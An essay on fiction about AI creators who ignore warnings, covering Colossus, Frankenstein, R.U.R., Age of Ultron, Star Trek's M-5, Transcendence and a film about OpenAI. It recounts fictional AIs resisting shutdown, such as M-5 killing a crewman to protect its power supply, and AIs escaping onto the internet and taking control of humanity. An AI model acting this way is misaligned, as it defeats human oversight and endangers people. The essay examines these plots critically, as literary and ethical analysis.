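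*The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) describes an exchange between Forbin and an equally worried colleague. The colleague suggests that scientists should be forbidden to read *Frankenstein*, and Forbin replies that it should be required reading for non-scientists. The colleague seems to be joking that anyone who took the book seriously would never build anything. Forbin's answer shifts the burden onto politicians, who decide what to do with what scientists make. He is partly right, since the President makes the announcement, but Forbin himself told the President that the machine was ready.

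Kirkus Reviews (1967) noted that Forbin's "nightmarish apprehensions" prove "only too true". They come true quickly, after the designers have made sure that no human can touch Colossus, let alone turn it off. The precaution makes sense for a weapon, since a defence computer that a saboteur could reach would not deter anybody. But it means that Forbin's misgivings could help only before activation, when he doesn't act on them.

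Forbin has a different character in the film, which opens with him alone among the banks of computers, then crossing a retractable bridge to the outside world. Weidenbaum (2020), in *KLAATU YOU (41)*, sees the gleam of a new parent in his eye. The film also moves the remark about *Frankenstein* to after the takeover. Colossus keeps Forbin under constant watch, so he pretends to be having an affair with his colleague Cleo Markham so that she can visit him and carry messages. Ruined Chapel's *Movie Review* (2022) recounts that they discuss *Frankenstein* during one of these visits, and this time Forbin says that all scientists should read it.

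In the film, Forbin finds out about the danger too late, and a better-informed man might have stopped. In the novel, he rightly suspects the danger but acts against his own judgement, which is harder to excuse and harder to prevent. More information would not have helped him. To stop, he would have had to refuse a President and give up the main achievement of his career because of a fear he could not prove.

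Both versions end with the machine predicting that Forbin will come to respect and love it. In the novel, Colossus has already destroyed Los Angeles, and Forbin begs it to kill him. It tells him instead that he and the rest of humanity will learn to respect and even love it. He answers "Never!", but the book's last word is "Never?", according to Wikipedia's *Colossus (novel)*. In the film, as quoted by The Next Reel, Colossus promises that Forbin will regard it "not only with respect and awe, but with love". He again answers "Never!", but the film does not follow this with "Never?"

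### The worship of Colossus

The President's joke about deification in the film comes true for many people in Jones's sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974). Five years later, an organisation called the Sect worships the machine, and Hachette describes its members as enforcing the machine's word and hunting for traitors. They worship Colossus even though it has banned art, watches everyone and conducts savage experiments to find out how human emotions work. In one experiment, it tests whether an artist will give up his life to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does. People now call the computer's inventor "Father Forbin" and regard him as its apostle.

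Cleo, now married to Forbin, secretly helps lead the resistance. The inhabitants of Mars then send a warning by radio. They are concerned that Colossus may extend its rule to their planet, and they offer to help get rid of it. Forbin joins the plot after Colossus imprisons Cleo. This time the people who are warned act on the warning, following the Martians' instructions to strip Colossus of its memory. They then learn that Colossus had foreseen an attack from Mars and was preparing to meet it, and that the Martians are on their way to a defenceless Earth.

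In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians demand half of the world's oxygen, and the conspirators have to bring Colossus back to deal with them. Colossus is still humanity's guardian when the trilogy ends. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the sequels weaken the first book's warning. They also make it harder to say what that warning was. But they show why it is sensible to find out what the person giving a warning wants, since the Martians were right that Colossus was a tyrant but were also planning an invasion.

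### Warnings from inside the project

Martin Caidin's thriller *The God Machine* (1968) follows Steve Rand, one of the main technicians on Project 79, a secret American government project to create artificial intelligence. Rand survives an attempt on his life before he understands that the machine has become conscious and is trying to control people's minds. He then sets out to destroy it with the help of a security agent and a mathematician. Rand doesn't have to weigh anyone's argument about what the machine might do, because it is already acting when he learns of the danger.

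Greg Iles's *The Footprints of God* (2003) is about Trinity, a project to merge a human mind with a supercomputer. David Tennant, who oversees the project's ethics, discovers that one of its scientists was murdered for refusing to accept its aim, and has to run for his life with his psychiatrist, Rachel Weiss. Tennant, an atheist, also has seizures in which he sees the beginning of the universe and seems to remember the life of Jesus. His doctor blames overexposure to a powerful brain scanner. By the end, it appears that someone has been sending him the visions on purpose, and they may be advice from a higher power.

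Iles reverses the violence of *Transcendence*, where the objectors do the shooting. In both stories, the violence cuts the argument short. RIFT gives Will no time to change his mind, and the killers in Trinity ensure that the dead scientist's colleagues never have to answer him. The murder also lets Iles turn readers against Trinity without showing that the dead man's objection was sound, because a project that kills its critics is wicked whatever its machine would have done. In both thrillers, secrecy also prevents people outside the project from criticising the machine, because they have never heard of it.

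### Five reasons for going ahead

The creators and their allies ignore the warning for five main reasons: ambition, rivalry, good intentions, love and inevitability. Most of them come to a bad end, but that alone does not refute their reasons. To refute a reason, the writer has to show through the events of the story what was wrong with it, rather than simply kill the character who gave it.

These stories often punish the creator's ambition but offer little argument against it. In *Ex Machina*, Nathan wants to be God, and two of his own androids stab him, but a humbler man's android might have been just as dangerous. Nathan's vanity does matter indirectly, because he keeps company that is unlikely to point out his mistakes. Before Caleb arrives, Nathan lives with a servant who, he says, understands no English, and Caleb has to sign a nondisclosure agreement before hearing anything about the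 research.

Jones gives a proper answer to the argument that a country must build the machine before its rival does. The Americans build Colossus for protection against the Soviet Union, and then learn that the Soviets have built Guardian for the same purpose. Once both machines are running, they link up and govern together. In the film, Forbin arranges to meet Guardian's creator, Dr Kuprin, but an assassin kills Kuprin first. RetroZap's *Colossus* explains that the two computers have worked together to keep the scientists apart. Each government had assumed that its own machine would be on its side. If this is false, building the machine first is worth very little. The answer would hold even if the two machines had fought each other, since neither was under its makers' control. It would not convince a government with good grounds for thinking it could control its machine.

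Jones and the film-makers also show that good intentions are not enough. Forbin and the President want peace, and Colossus provides it. Ruined Chapel observes that the computer isn't exactly evil. In its closing speech, Colossus says that people would destroy themselves if left alone, so it is still following its original priority of preserving human life. Its makers' good intentions shaped that goal but did not limit its methods, which include executing anyone it catches trying to sabotage it. Sci-Fi Film Fiesta (2020) describes the remaining choice as "obedience or annihilation".

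*Transcendence* presents good intentions more favorably, because Will does much of what Evelyn promised the conference. The reviewer for Christianity Today reports her husband's joking complaint that Will "did what she wanted, but he didn't ask her about it first". The complaint is fair because, even if Will's aims were good throughout, nobody in Brightwood or anywhere else had agreed to let him remake the world.

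Love is harder to classify because it involves a belief about the facts. Evelyn trusts the machine because she believes it is Will, and she knows what Will is like. If she is right, as the ending suggests she may well be, she has better grounds for trust than most gatekeepers would. Her death punishes her love but doesn't show that it misled her. Nathan does give Caleb a reason to doubt his feelings for Ava. He tells Caleb that he chose him for his emotional profile, expecting him to try to help her, and that Ava had an obvious motive for seeming fond of him. Once Caleb knows this, he can infer almost nothing from her apparent affection about what she will do when she is free.

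Nathan's death does not disprove his claim that such machines are inevitable, since nothing in *Ex Machina* shows whether someone else would have built an Ava. *Colossus* comes closer to testing it. The Soviets built Guardian without American help, so Forbin could not have kept such machines out of the world by refusing to work on one. Nathan could cite this as support. But if Forbin had refused, Guardian might have had no partner to join and only one country's missiles to threaten people with. The claim can be true of machines in general without excusing a particular scientist, because it matters how many there are, when they arrive and what their makers connect them to.

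### Why the plot needs the warning to fail

Jones would have no novel if Forbin told the President that he wouldn't hand over the computer. A creator can listen when the audience has already seen the catastrophe, as Miles Dyson does in *Terminator 2*, which opens with scenes from the future war. In the stories discussed here, the catastrophe is still to come, and a successful warning would prevent it. The creators therefore refuse to listen primarily because the plot requires it, whatever their refusals may also show about scientists.

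The warning is useful to writers, although Brown did without it. It gives the audience something to fear during the long stretch in which the machine is only being helpful. It also makes the creator responsible for what happens. The Forbin of the novel thought of the danger himself, so the outcome is not just bad luck.

The audience must therefore remember the warning, but it must be weak enough for an intelligent person to ignore. One solution is to give it to an unsuitable messenger. The young man who warns Will then shoots him, and few scientists would change their research plans on an attacker's advice. Another solution is to keep the warning vague. The young man accuses Will of creating a god, which Will can't check or disprove. If he had asked how anyone would turn the machine off once it had copied itself onto the internet, Will's answer about what man has always done would have sounded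 foolish. A third is to deliver the warning too late, as Garland does when Nathan explains Ava's motives after Caleb has already reprogrammed the doors.

Max's warning has none of these faults. Evelyn trusts him, he knows the system, and he asks her to do one specific thing while she still can. The screenwriter, Jack Paglen, had to put her husband in the computer to make her refusal believable.

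## What is the creator blamed for?

Evelyn Caster ignored a friend's good advice, so it is fair to blame her for what followed. Creators who never hear so clear a warning may still be at fault for something else. Storytellers have blamed them for making the being, abandoning it, working in secret, putting their own troubles into the machine, or helping to run a business that nobody controls.

Whether such a charge is fair depends on what the creator knew, what he controlled and what else he could have done. Aristotle thought people deserve blame only for voluntary acts, and that an act is not voluntary if the person is forced into it or does not understand what he is doing. He made an exception for ignorance that is the person's own fault. His example was a law that doubled the penalty for drunken offenders, because they could have stayed sober. Several fictional scientists are in much the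 same position, because they could have learned more about their machine and chose not to.

### Playing God

The most familiar accusation is that the scientist is *playing God* by taking on a power that no person should have. It hardly touches on these questions. The characters in Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1921) use the idea in at least two ways. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes living workers on an island and sells them worldwide. Its director, Harry Domin, tells a visitor, Helena Glory, that the elder Rossum wanted to take God's place "in some scientific way". Old Rossum was a materialist who hoped to prove that God was unnecessary, so he insisted on copying a man exactly, down to the appendix and tonsils. After ten years he had made something that lived for three days.

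His nephew, young Rossum, was an engineer and thought this ridiculous. He left out everything that a worker didn't need, and the company sells his simplified design. Domin says that the nephew was "playing at God" too, but only because he tried to build giants four metres tall, whose arms and legs kept breaking. Sturdier giants would have answered this criticism. Helena's old nurse, Nana, has a more serious objection. She thinks that making robots is blasphemy, even if they are harmless, and that God will punish everyone for it.

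Barthelmess and Furbach (2014), in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, connect objections like Nana's with a biblical pattern in which people try to be like God and are punished, as in Eden and at the Tower of Babel. They think the golem of Prague fits this pattern. In their telling, though, the golem protects the city's Jews well until its maker, Rabbi Löw, forgets to deactivate it one Sabbath, which sounds more like carelessness than pride. They also suggest that people in Japan are more comfortable with robots because Shinto has no rule against acting like God, but they admit that experiments on Japanese and American academics did not show a difference.

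Someone who doesn't share Nana's faith can still accuse a scientist of playing God, but then has to explain what is wrong with using the power. Parents make new minds without asking anyone's permission, and few people think they are playing God. But parents know roughly what kind of being to expect, and most of them stay to bring it up. Victor Frankenstein doesn't know what kind of being he will create, and he abandons it once it is alive.

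### Frankenstein: making or abandoning?

The title page of Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* quotes three lines from Milton's *Paradise Lost* in which Adam asks his Maker whether he asked to be made. The question is awkward for any creator, because nobody can ask to be made. Victor, a student at Ingolstadt, spends nearly two years assembling a body about eight feet tall. When the creature opens its eyes, he is disgusted and runs out of the room. Later he wakes to find it at his bedside, holding out a hand, and runs away again. The next day he finds his rooms empty and claps his hands for joy.

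The novel contains good evidence that Victor should never have begun. When his young brother William is murdered and a servant, Justine, goes on trial for it, Victor is sure that his creature is the killer. He calls what he made the result of "my curiosity and lawless devices". Years later he tells his story to Robert Walton, an explorer bound for the North Pole, and asks Walton to learn from his example "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge".

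Victor undercuts his own warning. When Walton's sailors want to turn back, Victor urges them in a speech to go on. As he is dying, he advises Walton to avoid ambition, even in science, then wonders why he is saying this, since another man may succeed where he failed. He has also examined his past conduct and does not find it blameable. Walton turns back only because his crew insists.

In *Frankenstein*, the creature blames Victor for abandoning him. When they meet on a glacier in the Alps, he says that he began life kind and that misery made him a fiend. He taught himself to speak by spying on a family in a cottage, but they drove him off when he showed himself. When he saved a girl from drowning, a man shot him. "I ought to be thy Adam," he tells Victor, and he promises to do his duty to mankind if Victor will do his duty to him. Victor admits to himself, for the first time, that a creator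 owes his creature something, and that he should have made the creature happy before complaining of his wickedness.

Barthelmess and Furbach point out that in some of the films the creature turns violent because of a mistake in how he was made, but in the novel he does not. They say he does all his harm because Victor would not make him a mate. This can't be quite right, because he kills William and frames Justine before he asks for one. Ill treatment explains his anger, but he still chooses to strangle a child who has done nothing to him.

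Students and staff of Marymount University argue in their notes to Frankenstein that Victor's own hubris is to blame in the 1818 text, while in the revised text of 1831 he is at the mercy of fate. That would give the later Victor a better excuse, but in both editions he runs out of the room when the creature comes to life.

Given what he knew at the time, Victor is easier to blame for abandoning the creature than for making him. Nobody had made such a being before, so he had no evidence that it would kill. He can still be blamed for hardly thinking about what might happen, beyond imagining how grateful a new species would be to him. By the time he runs away, he knows that the creature is alive and has nobody else. He could have stayed, or at least told someone. He knows even more when Justine is on trial, but he says nothing because he expects people to think him mad. He may be right, but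 he doesn't try to save her, and she is executed.

The creature then asks for a female companion as ugly as himself and promises to take her to the wilds of South America. Victor agrees and starts work on a remote island in Orkney. When he has nearly finished, he worries that she might be far more malignant than her mate, or refuse to keep an agreement made before she existed. The two might also hate each other. If they had children, they could endanger every future generation, and Victor doubts that he has the right to risk that for his own peace. He tears her to pieces while the creature watches through the window. In revenge, the creature kills Victor's closest friend and then his bride.

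Victor's reasons for destroying the female creature are serious, and one of them takes account of people not yet born, but some are weaker than others. He fears she will have children, for example, but never considers making her unable to, although he is building her body himself. Destroying her in front of the first creature was also reckless. His reasons also count against him because he could have asked the same questions about the first creature. He did not need to wait for a murder before asking what a being stronger than himself would want, or why it should follow his plans.

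### Tony Stark does it twice

In the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), written and directed by Joss Whedon, an enemy gives the inventor and superhero Tony Stark a vision in which his friends are dead and he could have saved them. Soon after, he finds what looks like an artificial mind inside a captured weapon, and he wants to use it for Ultron, a system to defend the Earth. He has three days before a teammate takes the weapon away. The physicist Bruce Banner asks whether they should tell the rest of the team. Stark says no, because there is no time for a debate and he does not want to hear that man was not meant to meddle.

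With this remark Stark uses Nana's objection, the vaguest anyone could make, as a reason not to hear any others. Ultron wakes while Stark and Banner are at a party. It attacks the team, escapes through the internet and eventually tries to exterminate humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it.

Stark did not intend to wake Ultron that evening and had not expected it to be possible. This would excuse him if he had been careful, but he was rushing an experiment on a mind he did not understand and had decided that nobody should check his work. Like Aristotle's drunkard, he was responsible for his own ignorance. He could have told the team and asked for more time. When they confront him, he reminds them of an earlier alien invasion and asks how they plan to stop the next one. Their leader, Steve Rogers, says they will do it together, and if they lose, they will lose together. This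 is a poor defence plan, but Rogers is right that the risk belonged to all of them and that Stark should not have taken it alone.

Later the team captures a powerful body that Ultron has been preparing for itself. Stark persuades Banner to help him load another artificial mind into it, again without asking the others. Banner protests that this is where everything went wrong before. Two of their teammates try to stop them by force, but a third finishes the job with a bolt of lightning. The result is Vision, who is gentle and helps destroy Ultron.

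A good outcome doesn't show that the risk was reasonable. But Stark has a better case the second time, because the mind he uses is JARVIS, an assistant he has worked with for years. JARVIS has recently been keeping nuclear launch codes from Ultron, which is fairly good evidence that it is on Stark's side. Having such a good argument gave Stark even less reason to hide what he was doing. If he expected the others to refuse, he already knew that they did not accept the risk.

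Secrecy is an old charge against scientists. *Frankenstein 2.0*, a study of bioengineers in science fiction films, describes the stock figure who works alone in an isolated laboratory on secret and even dangerous research, and traces him back to medieval alchemists. Stark, by contrast, has a partner, a famous team and a party going on upstairs, yet he keeps the work secret from almost everyone who could have stopped it.

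### Daystrom's copy of himself

"The Ultimate Computer", a 1968 episode of *Star Trek*, is about a scientist who puts his own mind into a machine. Dr Richard Daystrom installs a computer called M-5 on the starship *Enterprise* to see whether it can run the ship without a crew. He made his great discovery at twenty-four and won the Nobel Prize for it. In the quarter-century since, he has been trying to show that it wasn't an accident. He says his earlier computers, M-1 to M-4, were "not entirely successful".

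M-5 works well at first, but then it destroys a freighter, kills a crewman who gets in the way of its power supply, and will not let anyone disconnect it. In a war game it fires on friendly ships with its weapons at full power, killing everyone aboard the *Excalibur*. By this time Daystrom has explained that he made M-5 able to think by copying the patterns of his own mind onto its circuits. He talks to it like a father and tells it that they are both great. The machine seems to have inherited his fear of failure along with his intelligence, and it treats any attempt to switch it off as an attempt to kill it.

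Daystrom could not help being lonely and resentful, and many people have such feelings without harming anyone. But he chose to copy his own mind, when he could have used a steadier person's or nobody's. He also let M-5 take over a warship before telling its captain, James Kirk, that the machine contained that copy. Withholding this is easier to condemn than his feelings are. He may not have known how unstable he was, since people are often bad judges of that, but he certainly knew he had copied himself.

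Kirk can stop M-5 because Daystrom copied his own mind into it. Daystrom believes that murder is against the laws of God and man, and so does M-5. When Kirk asks it what the penalty for murder is, it concludes that it must die, shuts itself down and leaves the ship undefended. A computer without Daystrom's feelings might not have panicked, but Kirk could not have made it feel guilty either. The episode is therefore only partly an argument against putting a maker's mind into a machine.

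At the end, Daystrom has a breakdown and goes away for treatment. Nobody on screen asks what should happen to the officers who connected an experimental computer to live weapons.

### Geniuses and their private troubles

Stark and Daystrom are both former prodigies with something to prove, and popular films contain many scientists like them. In *Who Makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues (2023) counted the makers of artificial intelligence in films from 1920 to 2020. Of 1,413 films that had earned a lot of money or won prizes, 142 featured AI, and 86 of those showed or mentioned at least one AI researcher. This gave them 116 individuals to classify, including a few robots and aliens, as well as nine corporations led by men.

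Only nine of the 116 makers, or 8 per cent, were female. Women hold about 22 per cent of real jobs in AI, according to figures Cave and colleagues cite. The earliest woman they found was Frau Farbissina in the comedy *Austin Powers* (1997). They classed 38 of the makers, a third of the total, as geniuses, and only one of these was female. Their main example of a genius is Stark, who designs a circuit board at four, graduates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at seventeen, and later works out time travel in a night. The University of Cambridge's summary, *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI*, gives 37 geniuses instead of 38.

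The study also counted plots in which a man makes an AI for emotional reasons. He replaces someone he has lost in nine cases, makes an ideal lover in five, and makes a copy or an artificially intelligent version of himself in six. In a journal blog post about the study, Cave and colleagues grouped *Metropolis*, *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) and *Ex Machina* as films with "Frankenstein-esque" male scientists. Rotwang, the inventor in *Metropolis*, builds a robot to replace a woman who died, and the scientist in *A.I.* models a robot boy on his dead son.

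The report counts 19 of these emotional plots, "or 22%" of the male engineers. But 19 is 22 per cent of the 86 films and only about 18 per cent of the 107 male makers. The separate counts also add up to 20, presumably because one case belongs under two headings. Roughly four-fifths of the films do not have such a plot. Cave and colleagues connect the pattern with "womb envy", the idea that men make artificial life because they cannot give birth. Their counts cannot show that, and some of the films could have a simpler explanation, which is that giving an inventor a dead child quickly explains his motive and makes the audience feel sorry for him.

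Grief can lessen blame, because people in great distress think less clearly, but it does not remove it. Someone who has lost a son can still ask whether a robot copy will be safe or happy. These plots also lead the audience to look for the cause of the disaster in the inventor's private life. But in 32 of the 86 films the AI was a company's product, which a company could sell whether or not anyone was grieving.

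### Who is guilty in R.U.R.?

Čapek's *R.U.R.*, subtitled "kolektivní drama" (collective drama) in the Czech text, is about a company that makes robots. Ten years after Helena first visits the company, she is married to Domin, its general manager, and robots do nearly all the world's work. Governments have bought them as soldiers, and a newspaper reports that they have massacred more than seven hundred thousand people on a commander's orders. Humans have stopped having children. Then the robots revolt and surround the house where Helena and the company's managers are waiting to die.

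The managers spend much of this time arguing about whose fault it is. Dr Gall, the head of research, first blames the European governments that taught robots to fight. Alquist, the head of construction, says the crime was making them at all, and accuses the shareholders of destroying mankind for a dividend. Domin isn't sorry even now. He wanted to free people from poverty and degrading work, and says he would not have given an hour for the shareholders. Hallemeier, who studies robot behaviour, thinks nobody is to blame because the robots simply changed. Alquist then blames science, technology, Domin, himself and everyone else in the room.

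Gall confesses that he changed the robots in secret. For three years he has been making some of them more irritable and more like people. The technical director asks whether he knew what might happen, and Gall says he had reckoned on the possibility. Helena interrupts to say that he did it because she begged him to. She was afraid that the robots would come to hate people, and hoped that understanding people would make them hate less. Domin answers that nobody hates man as much as man does.

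Busman, the commercial director, offers to defend them both. He says Gall's experiment hardly matters because Gall altered only a few hundred robots, perhaps one in a million. Busman thinks the real cause is that there are too many robots. The managers thought they were in charge, but they were only filling orders, and each "miserable, greedy, dirty new order" added a pebble to the avalanche. He thinks people look for someone to blame because it consoles them.

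Busman's arithmetic doesn't account for how much a few unusual robots could matter if they organised the rest. Radius, who leads the attack on the house, is one of Gall's altered robots. Gall sold his best one, Damon, to a firm in Le Havre, where the first robots' union appeared. But the altered robots would have had nobody to organise if the company had not sold so many, so the disaster probably needed both Gall's experiment and Busman's sales.

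Gall therefore meets all three conditions for blame. He foresaw the danger, he controlled the experiment, and he could have refused Helena. This does not reduce Domin's blame, because one person's blame does not lessen when others share it. Domin ordered a gunboat six months before the revolt because he had noticed signs of trouble, but he kept the factory running. After the revolt began, when he wrongly thought it was over, he planned to build factories in every country and train each nation's robots to hate the others.

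Busman's claim that the managers had no control is also doubtful. They halted production as soon as the mail and telegrams stopped, though they had not done so over the massacre. They also could not say that a rival would have taken their customers, because the company owned the only two copies of the formula for making robots, and Gall could not have reconstructed it without years of experiments. The inevitability claim may be true of Forbin's computer, but it is false here. Gall may well have been right when he told Helena that the public would lynch anyone who tried to stop production, but the managers could still have made that choice, however frightening it was.

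The customers are harder to judge. A person who buys a cheap loaf of bread adds almost nothing to the demand for robots and probably doesn't know that it exists. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which many people together cause something terrible that none of them intended or could have prevented alone. But the governments that ordered robot soldiers are more to blame, because they knew that soldiers kill people. When Alquist says that everyone is to blame, he groups those governments with people who bought bread. He is also being a little easy on himself. He disliked the enterprise for years, prayed for God to destroy the robots and laid bricks to calm his nerves, but he stayed on as a director.

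Helena prays, and on the morning of the revolt she also burns both copies of the formula. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Prove You're Not a Robot* says she is horrified by the way people treat robots, but in David Wyllie's translation she gives a different reason. She thinks people have stopped having children because of the robots, and she wants the factory to close so that everyone can leave. She does not know that the managers were counting on trading the formula for their lives. Domin has told her nothing about the revolt because he thinks such matters "are not for you".

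If Helena had burned the papers ten years earlier, she might have saved the world. Because she burned them so late, the managers have nothing left to offer the robots, and Busman dies trying to buy them off with half a billion in cash. His original plan to trade the papers might not have worked anyway, because the robots had orders to spare nobody. Two of the managers tell Helena that she was right, since the robots can't make more of themselves and will die out in about twenty years. She can be blamed for acting without asking what the papers were for, but the men who deliberately kept her ignorant bear more of the blame for her not knowing.

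The robots kill everyone in the house except Alquist. They spare him because he works with his hands as a bricklayer, not because of his doubts.

### Why only one or two people?

Few films spread the blame as widely as Čapek does. Critics often say that they blame one or two brilliant, reckless people for what institutions and customers do together. Will Caster, for example, remakes the world from a desert town, so the audience need not think about its own phones and computers. The 2023 study gives this criticism some support. Its 86 films have 116 AI makers, or about four for every three films, and only ten have a corporation making the AI with no individual scientist in charge.

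Other people complain that too few makers appear on screen. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews in which experts described the usual stories as having an evil AI and "invisible programmers". Both complaints can be right. The machine seems to have come from nowhere if a story leaves out its programmers, while a story about a single genius suggests that a wiser one would have prevented the harm.

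The reply is that drama needs people, because an audience can't watch supply and demand the way it can watch a woman burn a manuscript. Čapek seems to have felt this too. When critics in London discussed *R.U.R.*, he answered that he "was much more interested in men than in Robots", as quoted in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. He keeps the shareholders, the generals and the people who buy the bread offstage. Six managers and Helena speak for them in a living room, and Busman explains the market while he does the accounts.

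A story needs characters, but it can have more than one culprit. A collective story is harder to write because the audience has to follow several people who are each partly right, and it may conclude that if everyone was guilty, nobody was. *The Ultimate Computer* could have dealt with Daystrom's employers in one more scene, in which someone asked who signed the order to install M-5.

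## What changes when the creators are real people?

Čapek could divide the guilt in *R.U.R.* as he liked because he had invented all the characters. A writer has less freedom when the creator is a real person. Some of what that person did is on record, and if the writer adds a warning that nobody gave, the audience may take it for history. Benjamín Labatut's novel *The MANIAC* (2023) is mainly about the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. The main characters of the film *Artificial* are living people, one of whom runs a company that does business with the film's original backer.

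### Von Neumann in *The MANIAC*

Labatut's novel has three parts, each about a different man. The first follows Paul Ehrenfest, a physicist at Leiden and a friend of Albert Einstein. In September 1933 Ehrenfest shot his son Vassily, who had Down's syndrome, and then himself. In Labatut's version he comes to sense an inhuman kind of reason growing inside the new physics and mathematics, indifferent to what people need. This is the book's early warning, but nobody could act on it, because Ehrenfest is in despair and has no particular machine in mind. Only the reader, who knows what von Neumann will go on to build, can treat it as a prophecy.

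The deaths are documented, as is a letter that Ehrenfest wrote to Einstein, Niels Bohr and other friends a year earlier but never sent. In it he wrote that he could no longer keep up with physics and saw no way out except to kill his son and then himself. The letter explains his despair without reference to any inhuman intelligence, so it is better to attribute the prophecy to Labatut than to Ehrenfest.

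The second part tells von Neumann's life through the people around him, including the physicists Eugene Wigner and Richard Feynman and von Neumann's second wife, Klára Dan. Each speaks in the first person, but Labatut wrote the testimony. Von Neumann never narrates a chapter himself. The others describe his work on the atomic bomb, game theory and early computers, one of which gives the book its title. Near his death, he says that before a machine could think as people do, it would have to grow instead of being built, master language, and play like a child.

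The third part of Labatut's book is about AlphaGo, a program made by the company DeepMind. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players at the board game Go, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. Labatut tells this part as a fairly straightforward narrative. AlphaGo can only play Go, but its place in the book makes it look like von Neumann's heir. Many other people's ideas went into the program, and a history of it would give them more room.

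Labatut's von Neumann also answers the charge of making a god. "Cavemen created the gods," he says, and he sees no reason why we shouldn't do the same. This is nearly Will Caster's reply in *Transcendence*, and it has the same weakness. The line comes from the novel, and there is no good reason to credit it to the historical von Neumann. Two of his recorded remarks about technology are gloomy, but neither is about making gods. His friend Stanisław Ulam recalled in a 1958 tribute a conversation about technology approaching "some essential singularity" after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Von Neumann wrote in a 1955 essay, "Can We Survive Technology?", that "for progress there is no cure".

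One objection to *The MANIAC* is that it turns mathematicians into madmen. Labatut did not invent all of this. Ehrenfest's breakdown was real, and the logician Kurt Gödel, who also appears in the book, starved to death because he was afraid of being poisoned. But by picking such cases and putting them together, Labatut suggests that mathematics caused the illness, even though most mathematicians stay well. Von Neumann gave famous parties and sat on government committees. The committees are the more worrying part of his life, because sane officials asked for his work on bombs and paid for it. A reader who concludes that only a maniac would build such things will overlook the danger from sane people.

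### A warning from the teacher

*Artificial*, directed by Luca Guadagnino and written by Simon Rich, also has a brilliant and awkward scientist, Ilya Sutskever (Yura Borisov). The festival's synopsis, in Awards Radar's *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’ Will Have Its World Premiere* (2026), begins in 2003, when Sutskever starts work under Geoffrey Hinton (Mark Rylance) at the University of Toronto. They study neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections. Sutskever believes he will live to see artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine able to do almost any intellectual work that people do.

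Hinton cautions him from the start. At their first meeting, according to the review on the trade site TheWrap, he asks, "Have you ever considered the link between knowledge and patience?" According to Filmweb's *Odwrócony Pinokio*, Hinton also brings up Pinocchio, who had to be honest, kind and unselfish before he could become a real boy. That is a sensible test for an artificial mind, and the film applies it to the men as well, since Sutskever cannot lie and Sam Altman (Andrew Garfield) lies constantly.

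The two scientists sell their small company to Google for $44 million, according to ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026). At Google, Hinton restrains his student's ambition because he first wants to know that such power is safe, according to The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026). Sutskever thinks he mainly lacks scale, meaning far more data and the money to process it. Altman and Elon Musk (Ike Barinholtz) offer to help. Sutskever wins them over at a dinner with a speech that ends "Feel the AGI!", and he leaves Hinton for the new company, OpenAI.

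The Daily Beast's *Trumpy Billionaire Tried to Kill This Movie* gives the fullest account of what follows. Musk leaves because progress is slow and competitors may get there first. Altman brings in Mira Murati (Monica Barbaro), and everyone counts on OpenAI's nonprofit status to keep it responsible. Then ChatGPT starts to make money, Microsoft becomes a partner, and Altman gathers power. By the time Sutskever understands this, he has only desperate measures left. He persuades the board to fire Altman and put Murati in charge, but Altman soon returns.

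Filmweb's reviewer sees the plot as a series of seductions, in which Hinton, Altman and Murati court Sutskever in turn. That makes Hinton's position weaker than Max's in *Transcendence*. Max was advising a friend who had only him and the machine to turn to, while Hinton has to compete with Altman, who offers Sutskever admiration, money and the chance to proceed without delay.

*Artificial* also has a stranger who gives a warning. Jason Schwartzman plays an unnamed man on a San Francisco park bench who tells Sutskever how the AI boom could go wrong. In ynet's *צפינו ב-Artificial לפני כולם*, a favourable review in Hebrew, he predicts that either dictators and businessmen will use AI to manipulate humanity or AI will rule everyone itself. The reviewer calls him the only person in the film who dares to oppose the technology outright. Hinton asks for patience but goes on building it. When Sutskever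 finally acts, he tries to remove one executive and leave the company running. As the warning passes from the stranger to the teacher and then to the creator, the person giving it has more power but seeks less change.

### Money and competition

By 2023 Sutskever is the creator, accepts the warning and has a seat on the board, so he no longer needs to convince anyone else. In the older stories, a creator in his position could have stopped the machine. Forbin could have refused to hand over Colossus, and Evelyn could have left the machine disconnected. Sutskever does act, but he loses because other people want the work to continue. According to Artportal's Hungarian-language festival report, *Most már világos, hogy az Amazon miért nem akarta kiadni a „mesterséges*, Microsoft's chief executive and a group of loyal employees bring Altman back stronger than before. Busman also thought that demand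 from other people drove the work, and that his company had only ever been filling orders.

Leaving doesn't help much either. Dario Amodei, another OpenAI researcher in the film, leaves because he thinks the company has lost its conscience, and founds a rival, Anthropic. The ynet reviewer sees him as stuck in a sandbox of his own making. His departure gives OpenAI one more competitor to race against.

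TheWrap's *Andrew Garfield Admits He Had ‘Deep Admiration’ for Sam Altman* describes a teaser, released in September 2026, in which Altman walks through an OpenAI compound to a vault full of weapons. His voice announces that "the future is inevitable", that countries will fall, and that "we get to be the ones to shepherd people into this new world". These claims don't fit together well, because if the shepherd makes a difference, part of the future is still open, and other people could reasonably ask who chose him. Altman also gets some of the worship that other stories direct at the machine. Filmweb describes two matching scenes. In the first, passers-by recognise Musk and ignore Altman, and in the second they fall to their knees before Altman.

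Guadagnino and Rich also make Altman a villain, which fits poorly with the rest of the story. If his character is the main cause, the race matters less than it seems to. But replacing him with Murati would have changed little if investors and rivals would have pushed any chief executive the same way. Both explanations could be partly true, and we can't tell from the failed dismissal which matters more, because Murati never has time to show what she would have done.

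### What is on record

The real board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications". Davis (2025), in *A Movie About Sam Altman’s Ouster and Wild Week at OpenAI*, adds that Murati became interim chief executive and that 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman came back. In dismissing him, the board did not say that he was building something dangerous.

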